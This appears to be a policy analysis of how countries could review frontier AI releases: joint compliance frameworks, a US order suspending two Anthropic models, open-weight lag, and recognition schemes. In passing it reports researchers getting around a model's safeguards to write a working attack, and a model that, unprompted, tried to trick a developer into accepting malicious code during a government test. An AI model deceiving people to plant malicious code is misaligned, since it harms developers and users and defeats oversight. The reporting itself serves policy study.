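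Companies can reduce paperwork by using one document for several jurisdictions when the rules are similar. OpenAI published a single framework in May 2026 to meet both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It uses California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it covers manipulation of the public as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Separate OpenAI companies are responsible for compliance in the US and the EU, and the Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

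A developer can use one document for both California and the EU because neither has to approve it before a release. If both did, a change that satisfied one authority might also need the other's approval, as in the example of Arland and Belmark. Corvane could limit this problem by writing a common core on testing and security, with a separate annex for each country's rules on customers and reporting. An authority that objected only to its own annex would not have to reopen the rest of the plan.

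### The suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the United States showed how far one government's order can reach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The US government orders it to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
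| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It restricted access by nationality, which is far harder for the company to enforce than a block on a country. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality at once, so it shut out Americans too. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order, which it calls the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the government had relaxed the controls.

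Most of what the public knows about the reasons for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It later explained that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and to write a working demonstration of an attack on one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more harmless requests to be refused.

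Approval in Arland or Belmark would not have helped their users keep the model. The country where a developer is based can cut off access in every other country, and in this case customers abroad also got the stricter filter that Anthropic had developed with the US government. Countries that want a say would need an agreement with the home government as well as a law of their own. Anthropic's draft bill, which would leave such decisions to a federal judge, would help prevent a repeat. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, the bill would bar every other department or official from suspending a model. But it would give foreign governments no role in the decision.

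### Moving abroad and using models internally

Whether a developer can escape an approval law by moving depends on what the law covers. If Belmark's law covers every model offered to people in Belmark, Corvane would still be covered after moving its head office unless it also gave up its customers there. If the law covers only companies based in Belmark, Corvane can leave and keep selling there. A law on training, like Salvador's, applies where the computers are, so Corvane could avoid it by training the model elsewhere.

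Moving is still expensive because frontier developers depend on enormous data centres, specialised staff and investors. Their home government might also restrict the export of chips or weights. A 90-day review alone probably wouldn't make a developer leave the United States, but a ban with no deadline might, particularly if foreign rivals could keep selling to American customers.

Corvane could more easily use the model during Belmark's 90-day review by keeping it inside the company. Its engineers could use it to write software and to help build the next model. A rule that covers only release would not stop them, and a longer review would give them more time to use a model that nobody outside the company could study. Belmark also has little power over what happens in a data centre abroad. It could require evidence about internal use before allowing the model to be sold in Belmark, but the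 model would already have been used by then.

OpenAI's framework covers some internal use, but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Accidents inside a company can hurt outsiders in other countries, as the Hugging Face breach showed, so the home country's rules on internal use matter to those countries too.

### Foreign and open-weight models

The US framework would not apply to many available models. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the framework covers only American developers of proprietary models, whose weights are kept private, and exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also reports that the framework does not cover open models so far. The gap does little harm to American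 companies now because the scheme is voluntary. It would matter much more if Congress made the review compulsory but kept the same coverage.

How much a review achieves then depends partly on how soon an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a wider gap of six to seven months for cyberattacks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, argues, partly from private test results, that the general gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate.

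If a review delays a closed model and nothing else changes, an open model of similar ability arrives sooner after the closed model's release.

| Review period | Time left if open models are four months behind | Time left if they are six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 92 days | About 153 days |
| 90 days | About 32 days | About 93 days |
| 365 days | None; the open model arrives about eight months earlier | None; it arrives about six months earlier |

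A year-long review would therefore leave people using unreviewed open models while the closed model waited. The table may overstate the problem, because some open-weight developers train their models on the output of closed ones, and a delay to the closed model would slow them down too. The lag between closed and open models is also an average, so the next open model could arrive earlier or later than expected.

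Britain's AI Security Institute treats the gap as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A 90-day ban that also shut out defenders would waste about three-quarters of a four-month gap. Belmark would do better to let banks, hospitals and power companies use the model under supervision during the review. Similarly, the EU's merger rules allow the Commission to let companies take some steps before clearance if waiting would do too much harm.

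A country could also extend its law to foreign and open models by requiring approval from anyone who serves a model to its residents, including cloud companies that run open weights for customers. This would cover most businesses, which rent computing power and have a reputation to protect, but not a criminal who runs a downloaded copy on his own machines. Meta's European licence had the same limit, since Meta could forbid use in the EU but couldn't stop people from copying the file there.

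### Mutual recognition, a lead authority and local conditions

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the others' approvals. Corvane would need only one review, and small countries could rely on the work of larger ones. But developers might apply wherever approval was easiest. If five authorities each approved half of all bad plans, and their mistakes were independent, a developer that submitted a bad plan to all five would get at least one approval 97% of the time. New Zealand's planned scheme for medicines requires approval from two foreign regulators. Under that rule, the bad plan would still be accepted 81% of the time.

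Drug regulators are cautious about recognition for similar reasons. Skerritt and his co-authors distinguish it from the more common practice of reliance, in which a regulator gives another's assessment great weight but makes its own decision. Britain can recognise a foreign approval within 60 days, but it excludes the first drugs of a new kind. A similar exclusion for AI would cover many frontier models, the ones authorities most want help with. Countries would also have to refuse to recognise plans that another country approved by silence. Otherwise, Arland's missed deadline would let the model into Belmark.

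With a lead authority, one body would review the plan for every country, as the European Commission does for large mergers in the EU. This would require fewer experts, who are scarce. If each of five countries needed the 28 reviewers in the earlier example, they would need 140 in total, while a lead authority could manage with 28. Fewer separate tests would also mean fewer accidents like the one Gizmodo describes, in which Mythos 5, without anyone telling it to, tried to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code in a live project during a British government test.

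But countries that rely on a lead authority are exposed to its mistakes. Many relied heavily on the American FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, China and the EU grounded the aircraft in March 2019 before the United States did, and Europe's regulator reviewed it independently before letting it fly again. The United States would be the obvious lead authority for AI because most frontier developers are based there, but few governments would want to depend on it entirely after June 2026. China, which runs its own filing scheme, would be especially unlikely to agree.

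Local conditions on use let each country decide for itself without delaying the others. Belmark might let Corvane release the model but forbid its use in power stations, or require identity checks for customers who want help with biology. This approach is suited to harms that stay within a country, such as bad medical advice. It does little against a pandemic or a cyberattack, since an attacker in Celand would not have to follow Belmark's conditions. Corvane would also have to maintain a different service for each country, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

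| Arrangement | Earliest release in all three countries | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition, including approval by silence | 31 March | The most lenient or slowest authority can let a bad plan through everywhere |
| Belmark as lead authority | 30 May | One mistake or one unfair refusal affects everyone |
| Local conditions, with no prior approval | 1 March | A country's conditions don't protect it from users abroad |

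A shared review modeled on Project Orbis seems the most realistic compromise for severe risks. The authorities could agree on a common core for the plan, a single list of questions and a 60-day deadline, then divide the tests among themselves and share the results. Each authority would still make its own decision and could reject the plan or add local conditions. Corvane would probably get compatible answers at about the same time, but the scheme would work only if the developer's home government shared its results with the others.
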